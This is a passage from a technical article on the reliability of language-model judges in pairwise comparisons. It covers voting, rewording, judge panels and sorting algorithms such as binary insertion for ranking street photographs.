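The estimate is too low when pairs differ in difficulty. In the mixed example, 26% of pairs conflict, so the formula gives an error rate of 15%, but the judge is wrong 21% of the time. The formula also has no solution if more than half of the pairs conflict, which can happen with a strong order effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave conflicting verdicts on 88% of pairs when Li had it compare advertising slogans.

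Li estimated ε from the ranking rather than from this formula. With 100 texts and no errors, the best text wins all 99 of its comparisons, the next wins 98, and so on. Errors move the scores away from this pattern, and Li looked for the value of ε that produced the same departure in simulations. The two methods should agree if the model is right, but they do not. When GPT-4.1 mini compared short poems, it gave conflicting verdicts on 39% of pairs, which implies an error rate of about 27%. The ranking gave an error rate of 13%, which implies conflicts on only about 23% of pairs. Allowing a different error rate for each order hardly changed the implied conflict rate.

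According to the model, the conflict rate can be at most twice the error rate, but in Li's results it was more than 2.9 times the estimated error rate wherever that estimate was below 20%. Li takes this as a sign that the estimate measures error better than the conflict rate does. A simpler reading is that one error rate cannot describe all the pairs. If conflicts occur mainly between texts of similar quality, they have little effect on the overall pattern of wins. Li also suggests that successive replies may not be independent.

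The most serious problem is that the method measures how consistently the judge prefers some texts to others, rather than how often it is right. In a test on paragraphs of random English words, where there is no right answer to which of two paragraphs is better, the method gave GPT-4.1 mini an error rate of 20.5%, as if it were right nearly 80% of the time. A judge with a fixed but mistaken preference would never produce a conflict, so its estimated error rate would be zero.

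## What repetition does not correct

In the earlier example of a persistent error, people think photograph A looks safer than photograph B, but the judge picks A only 10% of the time in either order. Two queries agree 82% of the time, and almost 99% of those agreements are wrong. The two-of-three rule picks A 2.8% of the time, and a majority of eleven votes about 0.03%.

A judge that picked A 90% of the time would give matching verdicts on 82% of repeats, whether or not A was the better item. To tell a persistent error from a correct preference, the designer needs outside evidence, such as human choices on a sample of pairs.

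Persistent errors limit the accuracy that voting can reach across a collection. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs and 10% of the time on the rest. A single query is then right on 82% of pairs. Two-of-three raises this to 88%, but no number of votes can raise it above 90%, because the judge's usual verdict is wrong on one pair in ten. Two-of-two has the same limit. It rejects 18% of the pairs of each kind, and 89% of the results it accepts are right.

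Real judges can be highly reliable but have low validity. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had a flip rate of only 1.3% on JudgeBench but matched the correctness labels on just 64.5% of pairs, where guessing would match about half. Some of its errors came from a strong order effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated its verdicts about as often and matched 96.4% of the labels.

### Votes needed to recover the judge's usual verdict

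In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan drew small random samples from the 50 verdicts for each pair and checked whether each sample's majority matched the most common verdict of all 50. Averaged over both judges, a single verdict matched 86.6% of the time, the majority of three verdicts about 90% and the majority of eleven 95%.

The number of votes needed depends heavily on the pair. On the 14 pairs with an average flip rate below 10%, three votes were enough for a 95% match. The other 15 pairs needed 15 votes to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. (The paper's abstract gives 15 votes for unstable pairs as if this were also the number for 95%, but the detailed results show that it is for 90%.)

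Some pairs are too close for voting to be practical and would be better described as ties. GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 46% on two pairs. If a judge splits its verdicts 54 to 46 between two answers, a majority vote needs roughly 420 queries to recover the more common verdict with 95% probability.

This curve measures agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. The study had no human verdicts on these pairs, so the "incorrect" outcomes that Yagubyan estimates, about 14 in a benchmark of 100 questions, are verdicts that differ from the judge's usual one. On one of the 29 pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose answer A all 50 times, while GPT-4.1-mini chose B 90% of the time. A few votes would recover either judge's majority, but the two majorities cannot both be right.

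### Essay scores and repeated votes

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine models met a standard threshold for a dependable score with one reading per essay, and the other three needed two. But the 12 models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). More readings by Sonnet 4.6 would make its score more precise but would not reduce that 189-point gap.

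A model that is equally harsh on every essay still ranks them correctly, but its ranking suffers when it is unusually harsh or generous to particular essays. After allowing for each model's overall harshness, Sunkavalli found that these tendencies toward particular essays accounted for 14.3% of the variance in scores, or a standard deviation of about 59 points. Differences between repeated readings accounted for 7.8%, or about 43 points. Averaging ten readings reduces the 43 points to about 14 but leaves the 59 unchanged, so the combined standard deviation falls only from 73 to 60 points.

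Even these figures leave out errors that all 12 models share, because a shared error looks like a real difference between essays. The models' scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56, though the human scores were probably imprecise too.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran the same judge one, three or five times on pairs of written answers, at a temperature of 0.7, and took the majority vote. On LLMBar, a deliberately difficult set of 419 pairs, Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, so four extra votes per pair added about eight correct judgments across the set.

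The votes added so little because they were usually wrong on the same pairs. The researchers measured this with an error correlation, which is 0 if votes err independently and 1 if they always err together. For repeated votes on LLMBar, it was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for judges from the Chinese company MiniMax. If a judge is right on an average share p of pairs and its votes have an error correlation of ρ, two runs disagree on a share

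2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

of pairs. For the Qwen3 judges this is only about 1% to 3%, even though random sampling was on. They were almost always right or almost always wrong on most pairs, which left little chance variation for voting to remove. A forecast that treated the votes as independent typically missed the actual accuracy of a LLMBar jury by 7.8 percentage points, while one that allowed for the correlation missed by 0.8.

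### Repeated ratings of traffic images

Repetition can improve validity when single ratings vary a lot. *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test* (Driessen, Dodou and colleagues, 2024) used 210 photographs taken from a car on German roads, each rated for risk by about 650 people. GPT-4V, an early image-reading model from OpenAI that newer models have long since overtaken, received four photographs per query and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The correlation between its average scores and the human ratings rose with repetition, reaching 0.70 after about 19 ratings per photograph.

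Each of these queries, however, contained a different random set of four photographs, so repetition also averaged out the effects of their order and of the other photographs in the set. When Driessen and colleagues showed GPT-4V one photograph at a time and asked about each 211 times, the correlation was only 0.38. The model answered "20" in 73.7% of those queries. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing each photograph alongside many others, which a ranking program can also do by comparing each item with more of the other items.

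The researchers then asked 24 different questions, each about 18 times per photograph, and combined the answers into one score. This raised the correlation to 0.78, higher than the direct question about risk reached even with about 175 ratings per photograph. The comparison favors the combined score, which used about 440 ratings per photograph. Many of the questions also asked about things other than risk, such as stress, comfort or traffic density. A question about the driver's confidence reached 0.76 on its own (with the sign reversed, since more confidence means less risk), so much of the improvement could have come from finding a better question.

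The highest correlation in the study, 0.83, came from combining GPT-4V's output with the car's speed and two measurements from object-detection software. Those three measurements alone reached 0.75.

### When pictures mislead the judge

Extra visual information does not always make a judge more accurate. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o which of two web-browsing AI agents had done a task better. GPT-4o agreed with the original human choice 79% of the time when it saw only a written record of each agent's steps. Agreement fell to 68% when it also saw animated screen recordings and to 48% when it saw only the recordings, although it reported more confidence in its verdicts.

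The researchers had already taken the majority of five runs, so chance variation is unlikely to explain all of the drop. But the test had only 25 tasks, and the difference between 79% and 68% is two or three tasks. People also found the tasks hard to judge. The majority of a new group matched the original human choice on only 63% of tasks, mainly because people disagreed about when to call a tie.

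More recent judges also make errors that depend on the images they are given. *VisionQ* (2026) tests judges on the output of computer-vision methods and scores them against the claims that researchers published about their own comparisons. The best judge matched 68.6% of these claims, against 32.2% by chance. On questions about fidelity to a reference image, four of the five larger judges scored 4.9 to 9.8 percentage points higher when they were given that image. Repeating the query without the image could not have supplied the missing information.

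*VisionQ* also provides evidence that judges may not answer the question they are asked. When asked which output was better overall, the judges kept most of their agreement with the published claims about specific qualities. A judge asked about sharpness might therefore answer with its general preference. If so, its verdicts would be repeatable, but a ranking by sharpness would contain errors that more queries would not remove.

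### Rewording the question

Changing the wording can average out errors that depend on a particular phrase. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five judge models five versions of the same instructions. The tasks involved scoring single texts or answering yes or no about them, at a temperature very close to zero. Five runs with identical wording had an agreement of 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Across different wordings, agreement averaged 0.40 in the main results. (Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 0.24.)

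Some rankings also changed with the wording. When the researchers ranked four language models by the correctness of their answers to factual questions, Kendall's tau between the rankings from different wordings averaged only 0.18. On one set of conversations, however, all five wordings gave the same ranking.

No wording was clearly best. In each of the three data sets with human scores, the original wording's correlation with those scores was within 0.02 of the best wording's. The best single wording had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.49, while averaging the results from all five wordings raised it to 0.54 or 0.55. One would expect this gain if each wording caused its own errors and averaging partly canceled them out.

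The study did not compare five wordings with five plain repeats, so some of the gain may come from having more judgments. Near temperature zero, plain repeats would probably have added little because they were so similar. At 0.7, agreement between identical runs was only 0.39, so there would have been much more variation to average out. The gains may also be smaller for pairwise verdicts than for scores, since on yes-or-no tasks the original wording already matched the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time.

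A designer can measure how wording affects pairwise verdicts by running each version of the prompt more than once, then comparing disagreement within versions to disagreement between them. *JudgeSense* (2026) did this and found that rewording the prompt lowered agreement more than repeating it. Suppose a judge picks A 90% of the time with one wording and 60% with another. Two runs with the same wording disagree 33% of the time on average, and two runs with different wordings disagree 42% of the time. The extra 9 points are the square of the difference between the two probabilities (0.3² = 0.09).

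### Panels of different judges

Different models could cancel out one another's persistent errors, but only where they make different ones. A common way to express this is the effective number of independent votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three votes with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.5 independent votes.

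Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of written answers. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three judges provided only as much information as about 1.4 independent votes. Three Gemini models provided as much as 1.6, so using different companies' models did not ensure independent errors. Some shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label.

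The table compares these panels with repeated votes. The estimates in the last column come from applying the formula to the error correlation in each study, so they also depend on the choice of pairs.

| Votes | Error correlation | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Three repeats of a Qwen3 judge, Yang and colleagues | 0.94–0.97 | about 1.0 |
| Three repeats of a MiniMax judge, same study | 0.66–0.71 | about 1.3 |
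| GPT, Claude and Grok, Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three Gemini models, same study | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Five small open models, same study | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Six leading and five small open models, same study | 0.19 | 3.8 |

A panel whose models err more independently is not necessarily more accurate. The majority vote of the five small models was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for that of GPT, Claude and Grok. Adding small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. On 300 pairs from a second collection, about safety, GPT, Claude and Grok were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

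A panel can also be worse than its best member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. On three sets of 1,000 questions, the panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one set and lost by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the others. On the first set, all nine models agreed on 319 questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. The effective number of votes was between 2.2 and 2.5 on these sets, and 2.0 in a separate test of pairwise judging.

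A different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns probabilities without writing an explanation. On those items, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, where about 50% would be expected if the errors were independent.

These panel results all come from text. In *InfoEdit*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were almost equally accurate on edited infographics, but similar accuracy does not show whether they were wrong about the same pictures. Mehmood and colleagues found that two models chose different images on up to 65% of pairs, so image judges may share fewer errors on some questions. A panel of such judges would cancel out some preferences, possibly including correct ones.

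### Repeating, rewording and changing the judge on the same budget

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates variation that shrinks with repeats and new wordings from differences between models, which shrink only if the designer averages across models. For a simplified case, suppose a program uses J equally good judges, gives each of them W equally good wordings and repeats each wording R times. If the sources of error are independent, the variance of the average is

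shared + judge / J + wording / (JW) + chance / (JWR),

where each word stands for the variance from that source. The "shared" term covers errors common to every judge and wording, and none of the three numbers reduces it.

Asking six wordings once each averages out as much random variation as asking one wording six times, because each query gives a new random result either way. It also reduces errors caused by a particular wording. Using different judges similarly reduces errors specific to one judge. These advantages disappear if the added wordings or judges are much worse than the original.

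Based on Sunkavalli's variances in the essay audit, three readings by one model leave a standard deviation of about 64 points, and one reading by each of three models leaves about 42. These figures assume that all three models score every essay, so that differences in their overall harshness don't affect the order. They also leave out the shared errors that the panel studies found to be large.

| What changes between queries | Errors that average out | Errors that remain |
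|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chance variation | Order, wording, the judge's own preferences, shared errors |
| Order of the items | Chance variation and order effects | Wording, the judge's own preferences, shared errors |
| Wording | Chance variation and errors specific to a wording | Order, the judge's own preferences, shared errors |
| Judge model | Chance variation and errors specific to one judge | Order effects common to the judges, wording effects common to the judges, other shared errors |

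Human judgments can reveal shared errors, but adjusting the average is not enough to correct them. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate each model's harshness and subtract it from its other scores. The typical error fell from 191 to 160 points, but the order of the essays stayed the same, because subtracting one number from every score cannot change a ranking.

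## Sorting by binary insertion

Binary insertion builds the ranking one photograph at a time, in these steps:

1. Put the first photograph in an empty list.
2. Take the next photograph and treat the whole list as the range where it might belong.
3. Compare it with the photograph in the middle of the range, or the higher of the two middle ones if the range has an even number.
4. If the new photograph wins, keep only the part of the range above the middle photograph. If it loses, keep only the part below.
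5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing is left of the range, insert the photograph there and return to step 2.

Suppose the list already holds seven photographs, ordered from most to least safe-looking: square, shopping street, avenue, park road, car park, alley, underpass. The new photograph shows a canal path. The program first compares it with the park road, the fourth of the seven, and the park road wins. That leaves the car park, the alley and the underpass. The canal path beats the alley, the middle one, and then loses to the car park. The program inserts it between the car park and the alley, in sixth place. A new photograph can go in any of eight positions in a list of seven, and three comparisons are always enough to choose among them.

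### The number of comparisons

The *k*th photograph joins a sorted list of k − 1 photographs, where it has k possible positions. Each comparison roughly halves the number of positions left, so the photograph needs at most ⌈log2 k⌉ comparisons (log2 k rounded up).

To add these up for n photographs, let L = ⌈log2 n⌉ and suppose at first that every photograph needs L comparisons, or nL in total. The early ones need fewer. The first 2^(L−1) photographs each save at least one comparison, the first 2^(L−2) save at least two, and so on down to the very first, which saves all L. The savings come to 2^(L−1) + … + 2 + 1 = 2^L − 1, so the worst case is

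n⌈log2 n⌉ − 2^⌈log2 n⌉ + 1.

For 100 photographs, this is 700 − 128 + 1 = 573 comparisons. If the photographs arrive in random order, the average is about 531, because some searches finish one step early.

No method can do much better than binary insertion. The 100 photographs can be in 100! different orders, and each comparison has two possible results, one of which leaves at least half of the remaining orders open. In the worst case, any method therefore needs at least log2(100!) comparisons, or about 525. Comparing all pairs takes 4,950. The difference grows with the size of the collection. For 1,000 photographs, binary insertion takes at most 8,977 comparisons, while comparing all pairs takes 499,500.

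A rough starting order can bring the count below this limit, which applies only when nothing is known in advance. The program might score each photograph once and begin each search near the place the score suggests. Bai and Coester (2023) prove in *Sorting with Predictions* that the number of comparisons an item needs then grows only with the logarithm of the error in its predicted place. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Podolak, Janićijević and colleagues (2025) used a keyword ranking in this way to help language models pick out the most relevant documents. Their insertion method, which scans small groups instead of using binary search, needed 23% fewer model calls than the method it was based on and gave slightly better results.

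### What one wrong verdict does

If the judge mistakenly prefers the canal path to the park road in the first comparison, the program discards the half of the list where the canal path belongs and searches only the square, the shopping street and the avenue. The judge then correctly prefers the shopping street and the avenue to the canal path. These verdicts cannot move the canal path out of the wrong half, so it lands in fourth place, just above the park road, instead of sixth. Two pairs are now in the wrong order, because the canal path ranks above both the park road and the car park.

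*How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) shows that in quicksort, another sorting method, one wrong verdict puts as many pairs in the wrong order as there are places between the two items compared. The same argument works for a single insertion. If all the other verdicts are correct, the new photograph ends up directly beside the one it was misjudged against, on the wrong side.

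In binary insertion, the misplaced photograph can also cause later ones to be misplaced. Suppose the next photograph shows a bus station that belongs between the car park and the canal path. The list now has eight photographs, and the program first compares the bus station with the higher of the two middle ones, which is the misplaced canal path. The judge correctly picks the bus station as the safer-looking place, so the program looks for its position only among the top three. The bus station then also ends up above the park road and the car park, even though every verdict about it was right.

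A wrong verdict can't be detected from the output. The program only compares pairs whose order earlier results have not settled, so the verdicts always fit a single ranking, however many of them are wrong.

### The cost and benefit of agreement rules

The last photographs added to a list of 100 usually need seven comparisons each. If each comparison is right 90% of the time, all seven are right only 48% of the time (0.9^7). Under the two-of-three rule, each comparison is right 97.2% of the time, and all seven are right 82% of the time. The table shows how many queries several rules need for the whole sort in the worst case, which is 573 comparisons.

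| Rule for each comparison, p = 0.9 | Queries for 100 photographs | All seven comparisons right |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 573 | 48% |
| Two queries, coin toss after a conflict | 1,146 | 48% |
| Two-of-three, stopping early | about 1,250 | 82% |
| Continue until one item leads by two | about 1,400 | 92% |

Two-of-two uses 1,146 queries but leaves 18% of comparisons, about 100 of them, without a result. Other schemes can drop those pairs, but binary insertion needs a result before it can choose the next pair. A third query after each conflict adds only about 100 queries in total, so there is little reason to stop at two.

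The program could instead treat a conflict as a tie and insert the new photograph next to the one it was being compared with. *Inclusion Arena* (2025), a platform that ranks language models, does something similar when it places a new model by binary search. It runs a fixed number of contests against the model in the middle of the range and stops early if the new model wins close to half of them. This is sensible with many contests per step, but not with two queries. A judge that is right 90% of the time on every pair would produce at least one conflict in 75% of seven-comparison searches, and the first might come at the start, when the photograph could still belong anywhere.

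Waiting for each result also makes binary insertion slow. If a reply takes five seconds, 573 comparisons in a row take about 48 minutes.

### Easy and hard comparisons

The 48% figure makes binary insertion look worse than it usually is, because it is calculated as if all pairs were equally hard and all mistakes equally serious. Early comparisons in a search tend to be between photographs that are far apart in the ranking. A mistake there puts the new photograph many places from its correct position, but it should also be less likely. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4V chose the same image in both orders far more often on random pairs than on close ones.

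This example uses a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores, in which the judge's odds of correctly ordering two photographs d places apart are e^(d/5) to 1. The judge is right 55% of the time on neighbors, 73% at five places apart, 88% at ten and 99% at 25. The table shows the insertion of the hundredth photograph. The last two columns give the chance of a mistake multiplied by the number of places it would put the photograph from its correct position, assuming that the other verdicts are right.

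| Comparison | Average distance between the two photographs | Expected loss, judge wrong on 10% of all pairs | Expected loss, accuracy depends on distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.5 places | 2.6 places | 0.4 places |
| Second | 13.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fifth | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sixth | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Seventh | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The second judge is wrong far more often overall and is close to guessing by the end of the search. But its mistakes at that stage put the item only a place or two off, and the first comparison, which had looked dangerous, now has the smallest expected loss.

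This also suggests that extra queries help most early in each search. For the second judge, a two-of-three vote would save about half a place at each of the second and third comparisons, but only 0.02 places at the seventh, where the verdicts are too unreliable for three to help much. A designer who can't use two-of-three votes throughout could use them for the first four comparisons of each search and query the judge once for each comparison after that.

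The example assumes that mistakes become rare as photographs get further apart in the ranking, but persistent errors need not follow this pattern. A judge biased towards evening light may prefer a sunlit underpass to the square every time. If that pair comes up early in a search, the photograph being inserted ends up far from its correct position.

### Repeating until a set confidence

A fixed rule such as two-of-three uses too many queries on clear pairs and too few on close ones. *Active Ranking of Experts Based on their Performances in Many Tasks* (Saad, Verzelen and Carpentier, 2023) uses binary insertion and continues each comparison until it reaches a set confidence. The paper ranks experts using noisy scores, each for one expert on one task, but the same scheme works with a judge's verdicts.

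The designer first chooses δ, the acceptable chance of any mistake in the whole ranking. A sort of n items makes at most n⌈log2 n⌉ comparisons, so the program allows each one an error probability of

δ / (n⌈log2 n⌉).

The chances of a mistake then add up to no more than δ. For 100 photographs and a δ of 5%, the allowance for each comparison is 0.05/700, or 1 in 14,000.

Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, give the number of queries this takes when the judge's accuracy is known. After every verdict the program updates the probability that A ranks above B, and it stops when either item is likely enough to be the higher one. In practice this is the rule of continuing until one item leads by two, but with a larger lead. It takes an average of at most

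lead / (2p − 1)

queries. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, a lead of four leaves an error of about 1 in 6,600, which is not quite enough. A lead of five leaves 1 in 59,000 and takes 6.25 queries on average, so the sort would take about 3,600. That is still fewer than one query for each of the 4,950 pairs, and the ranking would probably contain no mistakes at all.

For close pairs, 90% is optimistic. At p = 0.6, the same confidence requires a lead of 24 and about 120 queries for a single comparison. Saad and colleagues do not assume that the program knows how large the differences are. They find that the total number of measurements depends mainly on the gaps between neighbors in the true ranking. The number needed for each gap grows roughly as one over its square, so halving a gap requires about four times as many. They prove this for the full sort, but their simulations cover only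 comparisons between two experts. A program sorting photographs would need a cap on queries per comparison, after which it would record a tie and insert the new photograph beside the old one.

Binary insertion also takes more queries than the best possible method when verdicts are noisy. Gu and Xu show that, for very long lists and a judge that is wrong 10% of the time, the best possible method needs about 2.28 × n log2 n queries to get the whole order right. Any method based purely on binary insertion needs at least 2.67 × n log2 n, or 17% more, because every search has to be almost certain to succeed. The best method lets some searches fail and corrects the few misplaced items afterward. These figures describe the limit as n grows, so they are only a rough guide for 100 photographs.

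*On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking from Noisy Comparisons* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes a search that can reverse its earlier mistakes. At each step after the first, the program compares the new item with the items at both ends of the current range. If the new item doesn't seem to belong between them, the program goes back to the previous, wider range. Once only one gap is left, it tests that gap repeatedly and inserts the item only after enough tests succeed. In the canal path example, the program would have compared the canal path with the park road again and had another chance to return to the full list.

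The method starts by assuming that preferences are fairly clear. If the tests are inconclusive, the insertion is restarted with more queries per test. In the paper's simulations, where the better item won about 60% of the time, the method needed fewer comparisons than the alternatives. It still requires many queries for this purpose, since a test designed to detect a 60–40 preference can take up to 174 queries at the first step alone.

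### Repairing a finished list

The simplest fix is to sort the photographs again in a new random order. The designer can then average each photograph's places, or take the median of three sorts so that one bad search has little influence. Kendall's tau between two of the sorts also measures reliability. Three sorts take up to 1,719 queries, compared with about 1,250 for one sort with two-of-three. If the errors are purely random, two-of-three is probably the better use of queries. But a new order compares each photograph with different ones, so separate sorts can average out some persistent errors that affect particular pairs.

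Another repair is to recheck each photograph against its neighbors. Rechecking only immediate neighbors adds no new pairs, because the program inserts a photograph only after comparing it with the photographs on both sides of the gap. The recheck will therefore probably repeat any persistent error. It also moves a photograph only one place at a time. If the judge is right 90% of the time, a photograph that is 25 places out has only a 7% chance of reaching its correct place without a wrong verdict stopping it.

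A wider window helps with both problems. In *Decentralized Arena*, Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ranked language models by binary insertion, then compared each new model with about two models on either side, repeating this until its place stopped changing. They measured the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes.

| Method | Judgments, MT-Bench | Correlation, MT-Bench | Judgments, math | Correlation, math |
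|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary insertion only | 320,715 | 0.952 | 489,741 | 0.961 |
| Binary insertion and recheck | 521,495 | 0.957 | 808,074 | 0.962 |
| All pairs | 2,245,874 | 0.956 | 3,660,355 | 0.962 |

Binary insertion alone did almost as well as comparing all pairs, with about a seventh of the judgments. The recheck took over 60% more judgments than insertion alone and raised the correlation by 0.005 at most. It also made the result slightly steadier. When Yin and colleagues shuffled the insertion order five times, the standard deviation of the correlation on MT-Bench was 0.0019 with the recheck and 0.0031 without it.

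These results are encouraging, but each comparison in the study pooled the votes of many judge models over many questions, so much of the chance variation had averaged out before the program decided which half of the list to search. A sort with one query per comparison would contain more mistakes, and a recheck would have more to correct.

Computer scientists have also studied sorting when the same pair always gets the same verdict, right or wrong. The method in *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (2017) compares each item with those in a wide window around it, re-sorts the list and halves the window each time. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (2018) speeds this up by first using an error-tolerant binary search to put every item roughly in place. With high probability, every item in a list of n then ends up within a constant times log n positions of its true place.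 The 2017 paper proves that no method can guarantee a bound that grows more slowly with n, because some pairs have the wrong verdict.

Both proofs require the judge to be wrong on fewer than 1 in 16 pairs, though the 2017 paper's experiments suggest that the method tolerates about 1 in 5. GPT-4o disagreed with people on 38% of the street-safety pairs in the test by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues. The proofs also assume that errors on different pairs are independent. A judge biased toward evening light overrates every photograph that has it, and comparing such a photograph with more of its neighbors would not lower its rank.

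Correcting an error of that kind requires more reliable verdicts. Bai and Coester combine cheap, unreliable comparisons with a small number of reliable ones, which for street photographs could come from people. Their method runs the whole search with cheap comparisons, then checks the result with a reliable comparison against each of the two neighbors. If either check fails, it goes back through the search to the last point where the range was still right and finishes from there with reliable comparisons.

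In the canal path example, a person would agree with the model that the avenue looks safer than the canal path, but would disagree with it by saying that the park road does too. The program then returns to the start of the search, and the person compares the canal path with the alley and the car park. This puts the canal path in sixth place after four human verdicts. When the model makes no mistakes, each photograph needs at most two human verdicts, or fewer than 200 for the whole collection. Bai and Coester assume that the reliable comparisons are always right, which is optimistic for people judging street safety. A designer might use the majority verdict of several people on each pair.

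### Uneven numbers of comparisons

Each comparison involves two photographs, so 573 comparisons give an average of about 11.5 per photograph, but some photographs get far more than others. The last photograph to join the list gets only the six or seven comparisons in its own search. Earlier ones are also compared with photographs that join later. In a random order, the first two photographs get about 17 comparisons each on average and the fiftieth gets about 10. A photograph that joins early and stays near the middle of the list gets many more, since most searches start there.

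Binary insertion therefore doesn't guarantee any photograph more than six or seven comparisons, and some insertion orders can produce even fewer. If the photographs were inserted from safest to least safe, the first would take part in only two comparisons, because every later search would move toward the other end of the list. Shuffling the photographs before the sort makes this very unlikely.

A photograph with few comparisons can still be in the right place. If all seven verdicts in the last search are right, the position is exactly right. But if one is wrong, there is little other evidence to correct the error, and in either case there are too few comparisons to estimate a score with much precision.

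If the designer wants a minimum of, say, ten comparisons per photograph, the program can count them after the sort and add more where needed. The last photograph inserted would need three or four more. Pairing two photographs that are both below the minimum raises both counts with one comparison. Pairs a few places apart are usually the most useful, because the judge's verdict on a distant pair is nearly certain in advance and the judge has already compared immediate neighbors. The sorted list can't incorporate these extra verdicts, so the program has to combine them with the earlier ones, for example by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all of them and ranking the photographs by their scores.

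## Other ways of choosing which pairs to compare

Binary insertion needs at most 573 comparisons for 100 photographs, but each pair depends on the previous result, so the comparisons have to run one at a time. A photograph that is inserted in the wrong place also usually stays there. Other methods use more comparisons, or arrange them differently, to reduce one or both of these problems.

The simplest method is to compare all 4,950 pairs and rank the photographs by their wins. The choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier results, so the program can send all the queries at once, within the provider's limits. A single wrong verdict moves one win from one photograph to another, which at worst swaps two neighbors or creates a tie.

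Merge sort splits the collection in half repeatedly until every list holds one photograph, then merges the lists in pairs. To merge two sorted lists, the program compares their top photographs, moves the winner to a new list and repeats. Separate merges can run at the same time, but the comparisons within a merge must run one after another.

Quicksort picks a random photograph, called the pivot, and compares all the others with it. Winners go above the pivot and losers below, and quicksort then sorts each group the same way. All the comparisons with one pivot can run at once.

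Heapsort arranges the photographs in a tree, called a heap, in which each one has beaten those directly below it. The program removes the top photograph, repairs the tree and repeats. A designer who needs only the top few can stop the program once it has found them.

Sliding passes, also called bubble sort, start from a rough ranking. The program compares neighbors from the bottom up and swaps them whenever the lower one wins. With 100 photographs, one pass takes 99 comparisons and moves the best photograph to the top. Ten passes find the top ten in 945 comparisons.

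Adaptive selection methods use the results so far to pick the most useful pairs, such as those that are closely matched or those that decide which items make the top ten.

| Method | Comparisons to rank 100 photographs | Rounds that must wait for one another | Effect of one wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4,950 | 1 | Swaps two neighbors or leaves a tie |
| Merge sort | At most 573 | Up to 194 | Can put a photograph ahead of several better ones |
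| Quicksort | 648 on average | About a dozen | Misplaces a photograph by the distance between the two compared |
| Heapsort | Roughly 1,000 | Nearly all | Can hold a good photograph low in the tree |
| Sliding passes | Up to 4,950 | Nearly all | Holds a photograph back, usually for one pass |
| Adaptive selection | Set by the budget | Depends on the method | Later comparisons may correct it |

If each reply takes five seconds, quicksort takes about a minute and merge sort up to 16 minutes, compared with 48 minutes for binary insertion.

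These counts apply to photographs as well as text, but the findings about ranking quality may not carry over to photographs, because most of them come from text retrieval. In a typical retrieval test, a keyword search picks 100 documents and a language model then looks for the ten most relevant. A ranking of 100 street photographs has no keyword order to start from, and every position matters. The usual measure in retrieval is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100) and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten.

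### All pairs and the starting order

Comparing fewer pairs can produce a top ten about as good as comparing all of them. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) tested three methods with the open model FLAN-UL2, querying each pair in both orders. On one set of web-search questions, comparing all pairs scored 72.4, heapsort 71.9 and ten sliding passes 72.7. Averaged over seven other collections, the three methods scored 52.8, 49.8 and 53.6, respectively.

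Sliding passes did well partly because the keyword search had already put many relevant documents near the top. When the researchers reversed the starting order, the score for comparing all pairs stayed at 72.4, but the score for ten sliding passes fell from 72.7 to 64.8, and the score for a single pass fell from 57.6 to 26.0. Without a rough ranking to start from, results will probably be closer to those of the reversed test.

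### Batching and caching

Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* that the number of comparisons is the wrong measure of how much computation a method needs. They count model calls instead, each of which can process a batch of comparisons. They also reuse stored verdicts (caching).

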